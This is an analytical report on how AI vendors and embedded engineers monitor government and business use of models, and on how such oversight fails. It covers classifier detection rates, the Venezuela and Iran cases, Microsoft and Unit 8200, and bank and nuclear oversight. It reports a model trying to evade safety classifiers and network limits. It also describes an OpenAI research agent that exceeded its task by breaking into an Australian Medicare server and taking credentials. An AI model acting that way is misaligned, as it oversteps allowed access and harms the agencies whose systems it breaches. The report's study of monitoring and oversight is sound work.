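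At Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, the same traffic would produce 500 flags, which two people could handle. But the expert chemistry questions show that the number could be much higher. If 5% of the prompts were lawful requests that looked like surveillance, and the classifier wrongly flagged 26% of those and 0.1% of the rest, there would be about 14,000 flags, which would require 58 reviewers.

The true rate of violations may be higher or lower than ten in a million. For comparison, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to use a service without authorisation, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that the company monitored internally. These were the model's own actions, not misuse by people, but they show that a monitor may have to search a lot of ordinary traffic to find very few events.

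Ten minutes is also too low an estimate for some flags. A reviewer could dismiss a question about spare parts in seconds, but would need the purchase order and the legal file to settle the case of the 5,000 phones. Need-to-know rules would also stop four people at one command from taking over another programme's queue. If the embedded engineers reviewed the flags themselves, a team of four would have no time left to build or repair anything.

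Reviewers also cannot rely on a random sample of unflagged prompts to find what the classifier misses. In the original example, one violation remains among roughly 999,000 unflagged prompts. Reading 1,000 of them would take another 167 hours and have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. A weekly set of forbidden test requests takes less time, and if the engineer hides them in the ordinary traffic, they test the reviewers as well as the classifier. Ten test requests a week would give an engineer some idea within a few months of how well both were working.

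### What would be different on a classified network

The testers in these experiments knew they were attacking a filter. A commander's staff might ask for a summary of purchased data in plain words, believing they were entitled to it, and an administrator who wanted an answer could switch the classifier off. Published detection rates don't measure either situation. They also come from commercial versions of models, while the department may use versions that were trained differently and refuse different requests.

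The department could run its own tests, but it has said little about them. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 how the department had vetted the models of four companies that had just received contracts, an official said it was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

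*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing. Such testing normally checks whether a product protects the network and its data, so a product could pass even if its filter misses most requests for domestic surveillance.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. OpenAI's cleared staff could run the surveillance classifier on a month of real prompts without blocking anything, and add a few hundred invented violations. Government lawyers with access to the legal files would then decide which of the flagged prompts were real breaches. The test would produce two numbers, the detection rate on the invented violations and the false-positive rate on the real prompts, and publishing them would reveal nothing about any operation. The department would have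 to agree to the test. It would probably also decide whether anyone outside could see the results, because the draft contract clause treats usage data as the government's property.

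## What vendors knew about use in real government deployments

Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence of what vendors learn about their customers' use comes from cases that reached the press. This sample is skewed, because a vendor that finds a problem early and handles it quietly seldom makes the news. Three cases have enough dates and statements on record to work out roughly what the vendor knew and when: the US military used Claude in Venezuela and Iran, an Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website.

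| | Claude in Venezuela and Iran | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the service ran | Classified networks, reportedly through Palantir's software | Microsoft's own data centres in Europe | OpenAI's own systems |
| Vendor staff | Presence at the operations not known | Engineers worked closely with the unit | OpenAI was running the model itself |
| What the vendor knew | Little about particular operations | By its own account, nothing about phone calls | Nothing for 54 days, though it had the records |
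| How it found out | Disputed, perhaps by asking Palantir | From a newspaper | From a review that another incident prompted |
| What it could do | Ask questions, or withhold new versions | End the unit's access | Stop the model at once |

### Claude in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, US special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), two people with knowledge of the raid said the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what the model did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

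The Wall Street Journal reported that the operation used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, though Axios considered the connection unclear. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* said Palantir's platform could hold information classified up to Secret. If the Journal is right, the people in the operation used a Palantir product that included Claude, and Anthropic had no direct relationship with them.

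The parties dispute how Anthropic learned of the use. A senior administration official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the raid. The official said the question implied disapproval because "people were shot", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* reports that the Journal's sources described a more neutral exchange, in which an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used the model. Emil Michael later alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon about the inquiry (Fortune, 2026).

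Anthropic denied the official's account. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Because of that exception, the statement doesn't rule out a mention of the raid, which could easily have come up while two engineers discussed a technical fault. Scientific American describes a narrower denial, in which Anthropic disputed only that it had meant to signal disapproval of an operation.

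Someone at Anthropic probably did ask someone at Palantir about the raid. The official had a motive to make the question sound hostile, but the Journal's sources also described a question, without the hostility. They may have been some of the same people, so this is not strong confirmation. Neither Axios article explains why anyone at Anthropic suspected that Claude had been involved.

Anthropic was poorly informed on either account. If its employee asked Palantir, the company did not already have the answer, and if nobody asked, it had even less to go on. Yet a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied with Anthropic's usage policy in every case. Anthropic later swore in court that it could not read the department's prompts, so its confidence must have rested mainly on what its customers and partners told it.

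The department's reaction matters more for embedded engineers than the exact words of the question. The official said the inquiry had caused "real concerns across the Department of War" and that the department would reconsider its partnership with any company that might put an operation at risk. To find out whether a use is allowed, an engineer has to ask what a model's answer is for and who will act on it. If one question about a finished operation can endanger a contract worth up to $200 million, a vendor has good reason to tell its engineers not to ask such questions.

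Michael's allegation also raises a problem with relying on another company's engineers. Palantir's staff were in a better position than Anthropic's to know how the military used the combined product. But if he is right, Palantir reported Anthropic's question to the government, as one would expect, since the government is its customer. A model developer should not count on Palantir's engineers to tell it how the customer uses its model.

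### Claude in the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that the system used Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. The Wall Street Journal listed "target identification" among Claude's uses, according to The Intercept.

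On the first day, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* puts the death toll at 156 and holds the United States responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether AI had played a part, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation. By June the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

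Asked about the strike that month, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg, "We don't know exactly how these models were used," and said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. But he also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed.

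The objection is mostly right. Amodei could reasonably infer from Maven's general design that a person approves each strike, and Manson and Chang's description of a system that helps personnel decide fits this. But he could not infer how this decision was made, and he did not know whether Claude had suggested the site, how long the officer considered it, or whether the officer saw anything besides the system's recommendation.

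The pace of the campaign also doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 officers had divided them up, each would have had more than two hours per target, and planners may have prepared many of the strikes before the war. Someone with access to Maven's approval records could calculate the actual review time. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that the process could become so fast that human approval is little more than a "rubber stamp".

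An engineer with full access might still have found no breach of Anthropic's rules. Its red line concerns fully autonomous weapons, so read literally, it allows Claude to help draw up a list of targets if a person approves the list. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that such a process has essentially automated the targeting, even if it falls outside the narrow definition. More than three months after 120 children died at Minab, Anthropic could not establish whether Claude had contributed to their deaths. The case is therefore an example of a developer not knowing whether its model was involved, rather than of a developer missing a forbidden use.

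Amodei's answer also doesn't prove that nobody at Anthropic knew, since secrecy rules could have kept a cleared employee from telling him. The sworn evidence in California makes this unlikely, but he might have given the same answer even if an engineer had been working on site.

Amodei did not ask for more control over such operations either. He told Bloomberg that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers." Jack Shanahan, a former director of Project Maven, was less comfortable with the result and told a Stanford workshop that officers might use the time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of better ones. If a forward-deployed engineer's job is to make a targeting workflow faster, doing it well would contribute to that problem.

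### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had far more control over its service than Anthropic had over Claude. The customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. According to *‘A million calls an hour’*, an investigation by The Guardian with +972 Magazine and Local Call, Nadella supported a plan to give the unit a separate, customised area of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit used it to store recordings of millions of phone calls made each day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

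The system began operating in 2022, and the recordings were in Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland, according to The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers*. Microsoft's engineers also worked closely with the unit, building extra layers of security in Azure to suit its needs, according to company documents reported by Israel National News. This was much like an FDE's work, whether or not the engineers worked on an Israeli base.

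Microsoft says that its work for the unit concerned only cybersecurity and that it had "no information" about the surveillance of civilians or the interception of their calls. It also says that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting only briefly and did not know what kind of data the unit would store. But leaked records show him encouraging Sariel to work towards moving 70% of the unit's data, including top-secret material, into Azure. Microsoft's leaders may not have known about the intercepted calls, but they knew that the customer was a surveillance agency with a lot of secret data.

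It is less clear what the engineers knew. An engineer designing encryption and access controls has to know how sensitive the files are and who may open them, but not whether they contain phone calls or maps. Whoever planned the storage would also have known its approximate size. Arab News reports that the unit aimed to record a million calls an hour. If each call lasted one minute and took up 120 kilobytes, the recordings would fill about 1,000 terabytes a year. A customer storing drone video could need as much, so an engineer could not have inferred from the size alone that the files were phone calls.

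The published accounts do not show whether any engineer learned about the calls or reported a concern, which limits the case's usefulness as a test of embedded staff. If the engineers never knew, they needed better access to see misuse. If one of them told a manager who did nothing, having engineers close to the customer worked, but Microsoft's management failed in a way that better access would not fix.

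Microsoft had reviewed its Israeli business before the Guardian published its findings in August 2025. In May, after reporting by the Associated Press, it announced that the internal review had found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure to target or harm people, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Microsoft said that "based on everything we currently know" it had kept its human rights commitments.

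Microsoft's review and the journalists' investigation addressed somewhat different questions. A company could look for evidence that its cloud had harmed people, and find none, without asking whether a customer was storing a population's phone calls. The journalists also had sources inside Unit 8200, who told them what the data was and said it had provided intelligence for attacks in Gaza. Microsoft's reviewers may have had no such sources. But some of the journalists' evidence came from Microsoft's own files.

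*Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported on 15 August that Microsoft had opened an "urgent" external inquiry soon after the story appeared. By 25 September, Microsoft had ended the unit's access to some of its technology, after telling Israeli officials that storing the surveillance data violated its terms of service. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025) attributes the decision directly to the press investigation.

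The 41 days between those dates are the best evidence in any of these cases that a vendor can stop a government's use of its product. Microsoft could do this because the service ran in its own data centres. It did not have to end the whole relationship, and continued to supply other products to Israel's defence ministry, according to Amnesty International. OpenAI's stated remedy, terminating its contract, is much less targeted. But Microsoft acted about three years after the system began operating, and only once outsiders had told it what to look for.

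### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

The Australian case tests whether a vendor will promptly notice a problem when it runs the model on its own systems, with no air gap or security clearance requirement limiting its access. The case involved no customer, so it is not direct evidence of how a government might misuse a model.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model was working as an agent that could use software tools to carry out a task by itself. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to answer such questions from published statistics.

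The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, or late morning on 18 June in California. The agent retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and Australian ministers said the site held only aggregate data.

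TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date OpenAI found the Medicare breach, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI had the relevant records all along, but it searched them only after a different incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. The search looked for similar behaviour in older training and evaluation records and covered billions of runs.

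OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. On 10 September, OpenAI's security team emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tips about security faults. The agency's staff first saw the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the fault on 15 September. Word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that his colleagues had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. "It's not good enough," he said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

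The government had not detected the breach either. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. So OpenAI's review, though slow, found a breach that the affected agency had missed.

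OpenAI's first account also appears to have been wrong about credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In the September email, the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. Its later public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI had spent a month with its own records before sending the email. An engineer at a classified site, with partial logs and other work to do, would find it even harder to establish exactly what a model had done.

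An engineer embedded in Services Australia might have helped with the notification, because the vendor could have called the engineer, who could have found the agency's head of security the same day. But the engineer could not have shortened the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI knew, or made headquarters decide sooner to tell the government.

The episode differs from the department's use of OpenAI's models in several ways that limit the comparison. The model acted against OpenAI's intentions, whereas a customer who misuses a model wants the forbidden result and may disguise the request. The model also ran without the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products, and the company may watch customers' traffic more closely than it then watched training runs. On the other hand, a break-in is relatively easy to recognise from a log because the commands look wrong, while the request to summarise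 the movements of 5,000 phones would look normal. The 54 days therefore can't be used to estimate how long OpenAI would take to detect domestic surveillance, which could be less time or much more.

Later events give some reason for optimism. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet improperly. When another incident affected the New South Wales government, OpenAI alerted it within 48 hours, down from 84 days. This is the company's own account of a single incident, but the improvement is large. It came from an automatic alarm and a new rule to notify first and investigate afterwards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information." Cleared staff on a classified network would need both a similar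 alarm and permission to report what it detects.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also gave evidence to the inquiry. He said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable breach of an Australian government site. Anthropic could run that search because it held the transcripts, but it had no such collection to search when Bloomberg asked about Minab.

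### Whether an embedded engineer has stopped a forbidden use

None of these cases includes an embedded engineer who detected or stopped a forbidden use. The contract papers The Intercept obtained do not describe one either, but they set out what OpenAI's engineers may do, not what they have done.

If no such success ever became public, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. An engineer who stopped a forbidden use on a classified network could not lawfully describe it to a journalist, and the vendor would need the department's permission to announce it. The most useful interventions may also leave no record. If an analyst proposes to load a file of Americans' phone locations and the engineer says the contract forbids it, the analyst may drop the idea. OpenAI's agreement for classified work dates only from February 2026, so its engineers have had little time to build a record.

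The more likely embedded engineers' successes are to stay secret, the less an outsider can infer from hearing of none. Suppose the outsider starts with a 50% belief that the engineers have stopped at least one forbidden use. Hearing of no such case should lower that belief only to about 47% if a success had a 10% chance of becoming public, but to about 29% if the chance were 60%.

The chance that an intervention would become public probably depends on how the engineer intervened. News of Claude's part in the Venezuela raid reached the press within six weeks, although the operation was secret, and officials talked about Anthropic's alleged question because it had angered them. An engineer who blocked something a commander badly wanted might well cause a similar leak. OpenAI would also have liked an example to show its critics, and could have asked to publish one without naming the unit. A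 quiet correction that annoyed nobody would be much less likely to come out. A lack of public reports would therefore be better evidence against open refusals than against quiet corrections.

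## Embedded engineers in private companies

Embedded engineers should be easier to study in private companies than on classified networks, because banks and hospitals can talk about their software without a government's permission and vendors like to publicise successful projects. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 800 forward-deployed engineers in mid-November 2026, most hired within the past year, according to a Barron's estimate published in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. Neither company discloses the number, which Barron's compiled from LinkedIn data and from the firms that the two companies had bought.

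The laboratories are hiring embedded engineers mainly to increase revenue. OpenAI's revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter and now exceeds its revenue from consumers. Emma Rowand, an analyst at Activant Capital, told Barron's that the laboratories are building "land-grab vehicles, and the land is operational dependency". A bank that depends on a model for its daily work will also find it harder to switch the model off when something goes wrong.

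### The deployment companies of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate companies to supply engineers, both backed by outside investors. Anthropic's venture is for customers that cannot build AI systems themselves. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) mentions community banks and regional health systems, and names Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs as partners. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) put the venture at $1.5 billion. The venture's engineers come largely from Fractional AI, which gave up an 11-month partnership with OpenAI to join, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). In July the venture took the name Ode with Anthropic, and Hellman & Friedman (2026) described it as a standalone company.

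OpenAI kept majority ownership and control of its own unit, the OpenAI Deployment Company. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) listed 19 partners, more than $4 billion of initial investment and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a consultancy OpenAI had agreed to buy. Dina (2026) reports a second purchase in July in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*.

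These arrangements make it less clear whom an embedded engineer works for. The investment firms and consultancies behind OpenAI's unit sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so the same firm may own part of both the customer and the engineer's employer. Many embedded engineers will not be employed by a laboratory. Mint reports that OpenAI wants to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of 2026, and that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 FDEs by the end of 2027, starting with staff from Accenture, Bain, Deloitte and McKinsey. A Deloitte consultant who noticed a bank misusing Claude would report to Deloitte, whose client is the bank.

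### What the engineers are hired to do

The table covers five FDE job descriptions from the two laboratories. It separates duties from qualifications and measures of success, because a company can hire someone who understands guardrails without making guardrails part of the job.

| Posting | Testing, guardrails, monitoring or incident response among the duties | Mentioned elsewhere in the posting |
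|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* | Tests, privacy and security safeguards, human review, monitoring, escalation paths | Tests that show whether a system is ready to launch |
| OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* (London) | None | Feedback from tests, as one measure of success |
| OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Financial Services* | None | The same |
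| OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Legal* | None | Testing, guardrails and learning from incidents, as qualifications |
| Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer* | None | Testing, as a qualification; "high standards for safety and reliability" |

Only the healthcare posting includes any of these controls among the engineer's duties. The duties in the other four are building, delivery, adoption and feedback to the vendor. None sets a revenue target, but Anthropic advertises the job under "Sales" and asks its engineers to "proactively identify new opportunities for AI deployment". OpenAI's posting for engineers who will work in banks lists the same duties as its general posting in London.

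Five advertisements are a small sample, and engineers may test their systems thoroughly even if the advertisements don't mention it. At the Spanish bank BBVA, an OpenAI engineer helped build a tool for analysing credit risk after the bank's own team had worked on it for months. The engineer added AI agents to check the other agents' output. The bank says accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to Zhao Ying's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

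That is a real improvement if the figures are right, but the tool would still be wrong in one case out of five, and automated checks on software do not replace a loan officer's approval. BBVA is also not an independent source, since it is a founding partner of OpenAI's unit, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BBVA’s Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company*. OpenAI's launch announcement lists Tesco and Virgin Atlantic among Tomoro's clients but gives no error rates or incident counts for them.

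Survey evidence is thin too. Mint cites a July 2025 MIT report which found that about 95% of companies had seen no return on their AI investments, and says that researchers blame poor implementation. The article doesn't describe the sample or name the sponsor. It also doesn't compare companies with and without embedded engineers, so the figure cannot show that FDEs improve returns. Financial returns are also weak evidence of safety, because a tool can save a bank money while wrongly refusing loans.

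### A loan tool from design to handoff

Suppose a European bank wants a model to read personal loan applications and recommend whether to lend. A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) would have to build five controls into the tool. The numbers in this example are invented.

The FDE starts with a test set of 1,000 old applications for which experienced loan officers have agreed on the right recommendation. The set includes awkward cases, such as applicants with two employers or a missing payslip. The bank's own model-testing team keeps another 300 applications that the engineer never sees. Otherwise the engineer might adjust the tool until it passed the first 1,000 without noticing that it did worse on new ones.

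The tool shows an officer its recommendation beside the documents it relied on, and cannot send the applicant a letter until the officer decides. The log records the documents, the model version, the instructions the model received, its recommendation, the officer's decision, and how long the decision took.

The alert depends on a weekly check in which officers redo 200 randomly chosen finished cases without seeing the recommendation. If the tool is normally wrong in 2% of cases, they should find about four errors. An alert set at nine errors would go off by chance about once a year. If the error rate rose to 6%, the alert would have about an 85% chance of going off in the first week.

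When the alarm goes off, a named bank employee can roll back to the previous version of the model and its instructions. If that version is faulty too, officers go back to reading applications themselves, provided the bank still has enough of them. A rollback doesn't help applicants the bank has already refused, so somebody must use the log to find them and reconsider their cases.

| Control | What the FDE does before leaving | What the bank must do afterwards |
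|---|---|---|
| Test set | Builds it with the officers and runs it | Add new kinds of case, and run it whenever the model changes |
| Human approval | Builds the screen and the block on unapproved letters | Train officers and give them enough time for each case |
| Log | Sets up the records and checks that they are complete | Store them and control who reads them |
| Alert | Chooses the sample and the threshold | Recheck cases every week and respond to alerts |
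| Rollback | Rehearses the return to the old version | Decide when to use it, and review past refusals |

OpenAI's healthcare posting covers much of the middle column but does not mention rollback. It makes the engineer responsible for the work through "handoff" and lists no duty to monitor the system afterwards. However, Zhao reports that Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house FDE programme, said engagements last from months to years, usually with teams of one to five engineers.

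The bank can easily weaken these controls after the engineer leaves. If each recheck takes 15 minutes, rechecking 200 cases takes 50 hours of officers' time every week. A new manager might cut the sample to 50 and leave the threshold at nine errors. At an error rate of 6%, the officers would find about three errors a week, and the alert would go off less than once in 300 weeks. The dashboard would still show the alert as switched on. The engineer who chose the threshold would probably have spotted the mistake, but the bank's remaining staff may not know why it was set at nine.

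These controls are also designed to catch mistakes, which the bank wants to avoid. They would be much less effective against misuse that the bank wanted. If the manager added an instruction to mark down applicants from certain postcodes, and officers received the same instruction, they would agree with the tool when they rechecked its cases and the alert would not trigger. An engineer still on site might see the new instruction.

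### What the vendor can see afterwards

Vendors often keep prompts and answers for a limited time so that they can investigate abuse. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, which suits banks and hospitals with sensitive records, they can't keep them. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but if the vendor later learns of a new kind of misuse, it has no old traffic to search. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching stored records, which it could not have done for a customer with such an agreement.

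Under these terms, the bank can keep its own log and let an FDE read it. The engineer may then be the only person from the vendor who sees what users ask, much like a cleared engineer on an air-gapped network. The vendor loses that access when the engineer leaves.

Many companies also buy a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The cloud provider runs the model and handles the customer's account, and the laboratory that trained the model may not see the prompts or the name of the user. If a consultancy built the application, another company sits between the laboratory and the customer. An FDE from the laboratory could learn how one bank uses the model, but the laboratory could not send an engineer to every customer of a cloud provider.

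Confidentiality limits what an engineer can pass on. In the United States, a vendor that handles patient records for a hospital must normally sign an agreement restricting how it uses and discloses them. At a law firm, showing a client's file to colleagues at OpenAI could put the client's legal privilege at risk. An engineer could still report a suspicion in general terms, or ask the customer for permission to say more. The penalties are usually milder than for classified work, since breaking a commercial confidentiality agreement generally leads to a lawsuit rather than prosecution.

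### Duties that stay with the customer

US bank regulators have long expected banks to check the models they use, including those they buy. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes validating a model, generally before first use, and then monitoring its results. If a bank customises a vendor's model, it should also document and evaluate the changes. These principles apply even if the vendor withholds its code and data.

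An FDE could produce much of the evidence for this, such as the test results and a record of every adjustment. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. The engineer who built the loan tool has the knowledge but is not independent. Outside parties may validate a vendor's product, so the bank could hire another firm to do it, though the bank would remain responsible for the result.

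However, the guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, including the language models that FDEs install. It says only that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for these systems. It sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Most of the community banks that Anthropic's venture hopes to serve are far smaller, so the guidance is least likely to apply to the customers with the least expertise of their own.

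Regulators have begun to fill the gap by questioning banks. When the guidance came out, the OCC, the federal office that supervises national banks, said the agencies also planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By June, examiners were asking banks about their AI vendors, subcontractors and "kill switches", according to people quoted in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October they were also asking who approves the actions of AI agents and whether banks can audit them.

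On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says the framework covers human approval of consequential decisions, records detailed enough to reconstruct what an AI system did, and procedures for suspending a system or reversing its actions. It creates no new requirements, but a bank whose engineer left without setting up a log or a rollback procedure would have trouble answering questions from an examiner, who works for neither the bank nor the vendor.

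The European Union's AI Act goes further and puts binding duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. The Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so it would cover the loan tool. The bank would have to follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would also have to monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and notify others if it found a serious risk.

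Vendor staff can write those instructions, train the officers and set up the logs. They could also monitor the system under a contract, but the legal duty would stay with the bank. The Act applies its strictest rules on testing and documentation to the "provider", which includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that commissions its own loan tool from an FDE could well be the provider as well as the deployer.

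None of this binds the bank yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A loan tool that an FDE finishes in late 2026 could run for a year before the duties begin. Even then, the Act generally exempts systems already in use unless their design changes significantly.

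## What embedded overseers have achieved in other industries

Government examiners work inside the largest banks, and embedded overseers also work at nuclear plants, at Boeing and on Microsoft's government cloud. These four cases are the closest comparisons with a forward-deployed engineer. In each, official inquiries or journalists have examined what the overseers caught and missed.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

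The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country. The NRC says it has about 150 of these inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. At the power plants, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the faults it has recorded. Federal rules require a plant to give them an office and the same site access as a regular employee. Plant workers can bring them safety complaints. If an inspector finds a serious fault, the NRC decides how to respond and can order a reactor to shut down.

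Inspectors usually live near the plant, so they could easily adopt its staff's point of view. The NRC reassigns them after at most seven years and discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees. In its inspection manual, the NRC also instructs managers to observe inspectors at work and check that they show neither partiality nor antagonism. However, NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, lists an investigation into inconsistent guidance on inspectors' tours of duty and objectivity.

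The inspectors' effect on plant safety is hard to measure because no plants without inspectors remain for comparison. The programme started with 20 inspectors in 1978 and reached every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. An NRC employee told CNN that "we have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. This is one insider's account, given while the agency was planning to cut inspections.

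The best-documented failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining still held the pressure. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. NRC staff at the site had full access and had seen signs of the leak, but had not understood what they meant. NRC headquarters had the power to close the plant and had drafted an order to shut it for inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February 2002.

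In a later case, at Diablo Canyon in California, a pipe in a backup cooling system corroded out of sight under its insulation, and the leak was found two months after an inspection of the system. The inspector general looked into allegations that the inspection had been inadequate, while the NRC's staff defended the inspectors' use of the agency's procedures. The allegations and the defense could both be right, because an inspector can follow a procedure correctly without removing the insulation.

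Nuclear plant inspectors are independent of the plant, but their own government can still give them too little support or cut their hours. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014) examined the agency's support for them, and Lochbaum (2015), in *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line*, reported that only about half of them considered it adequate. In March 2026 the commission voted for changes that, with other measures, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this by the industry's improved record and says the two inspectors at each plant will stay.

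### Examiners inside large banks

Banking provides better evidence that supervision works, because some banks get more of it than others for reasons unrelated to their risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) uses records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time. The largest banks in each district receive extra attention, so a medium-sized bank gets more of it in a district of small banks than it would in New York. The paper compares such banks with similar ones that ranked lower by size in their own districts. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans and steadier results, and they grew and earned as much as the others.

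A supervisor's distance from the bank seems to matter too. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), by Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, found that after the OCC closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. Neither study isolates the effect of giving examiners desks inside the bank, but together they suggest that frequent attention from nearby supervisors reduces risk.

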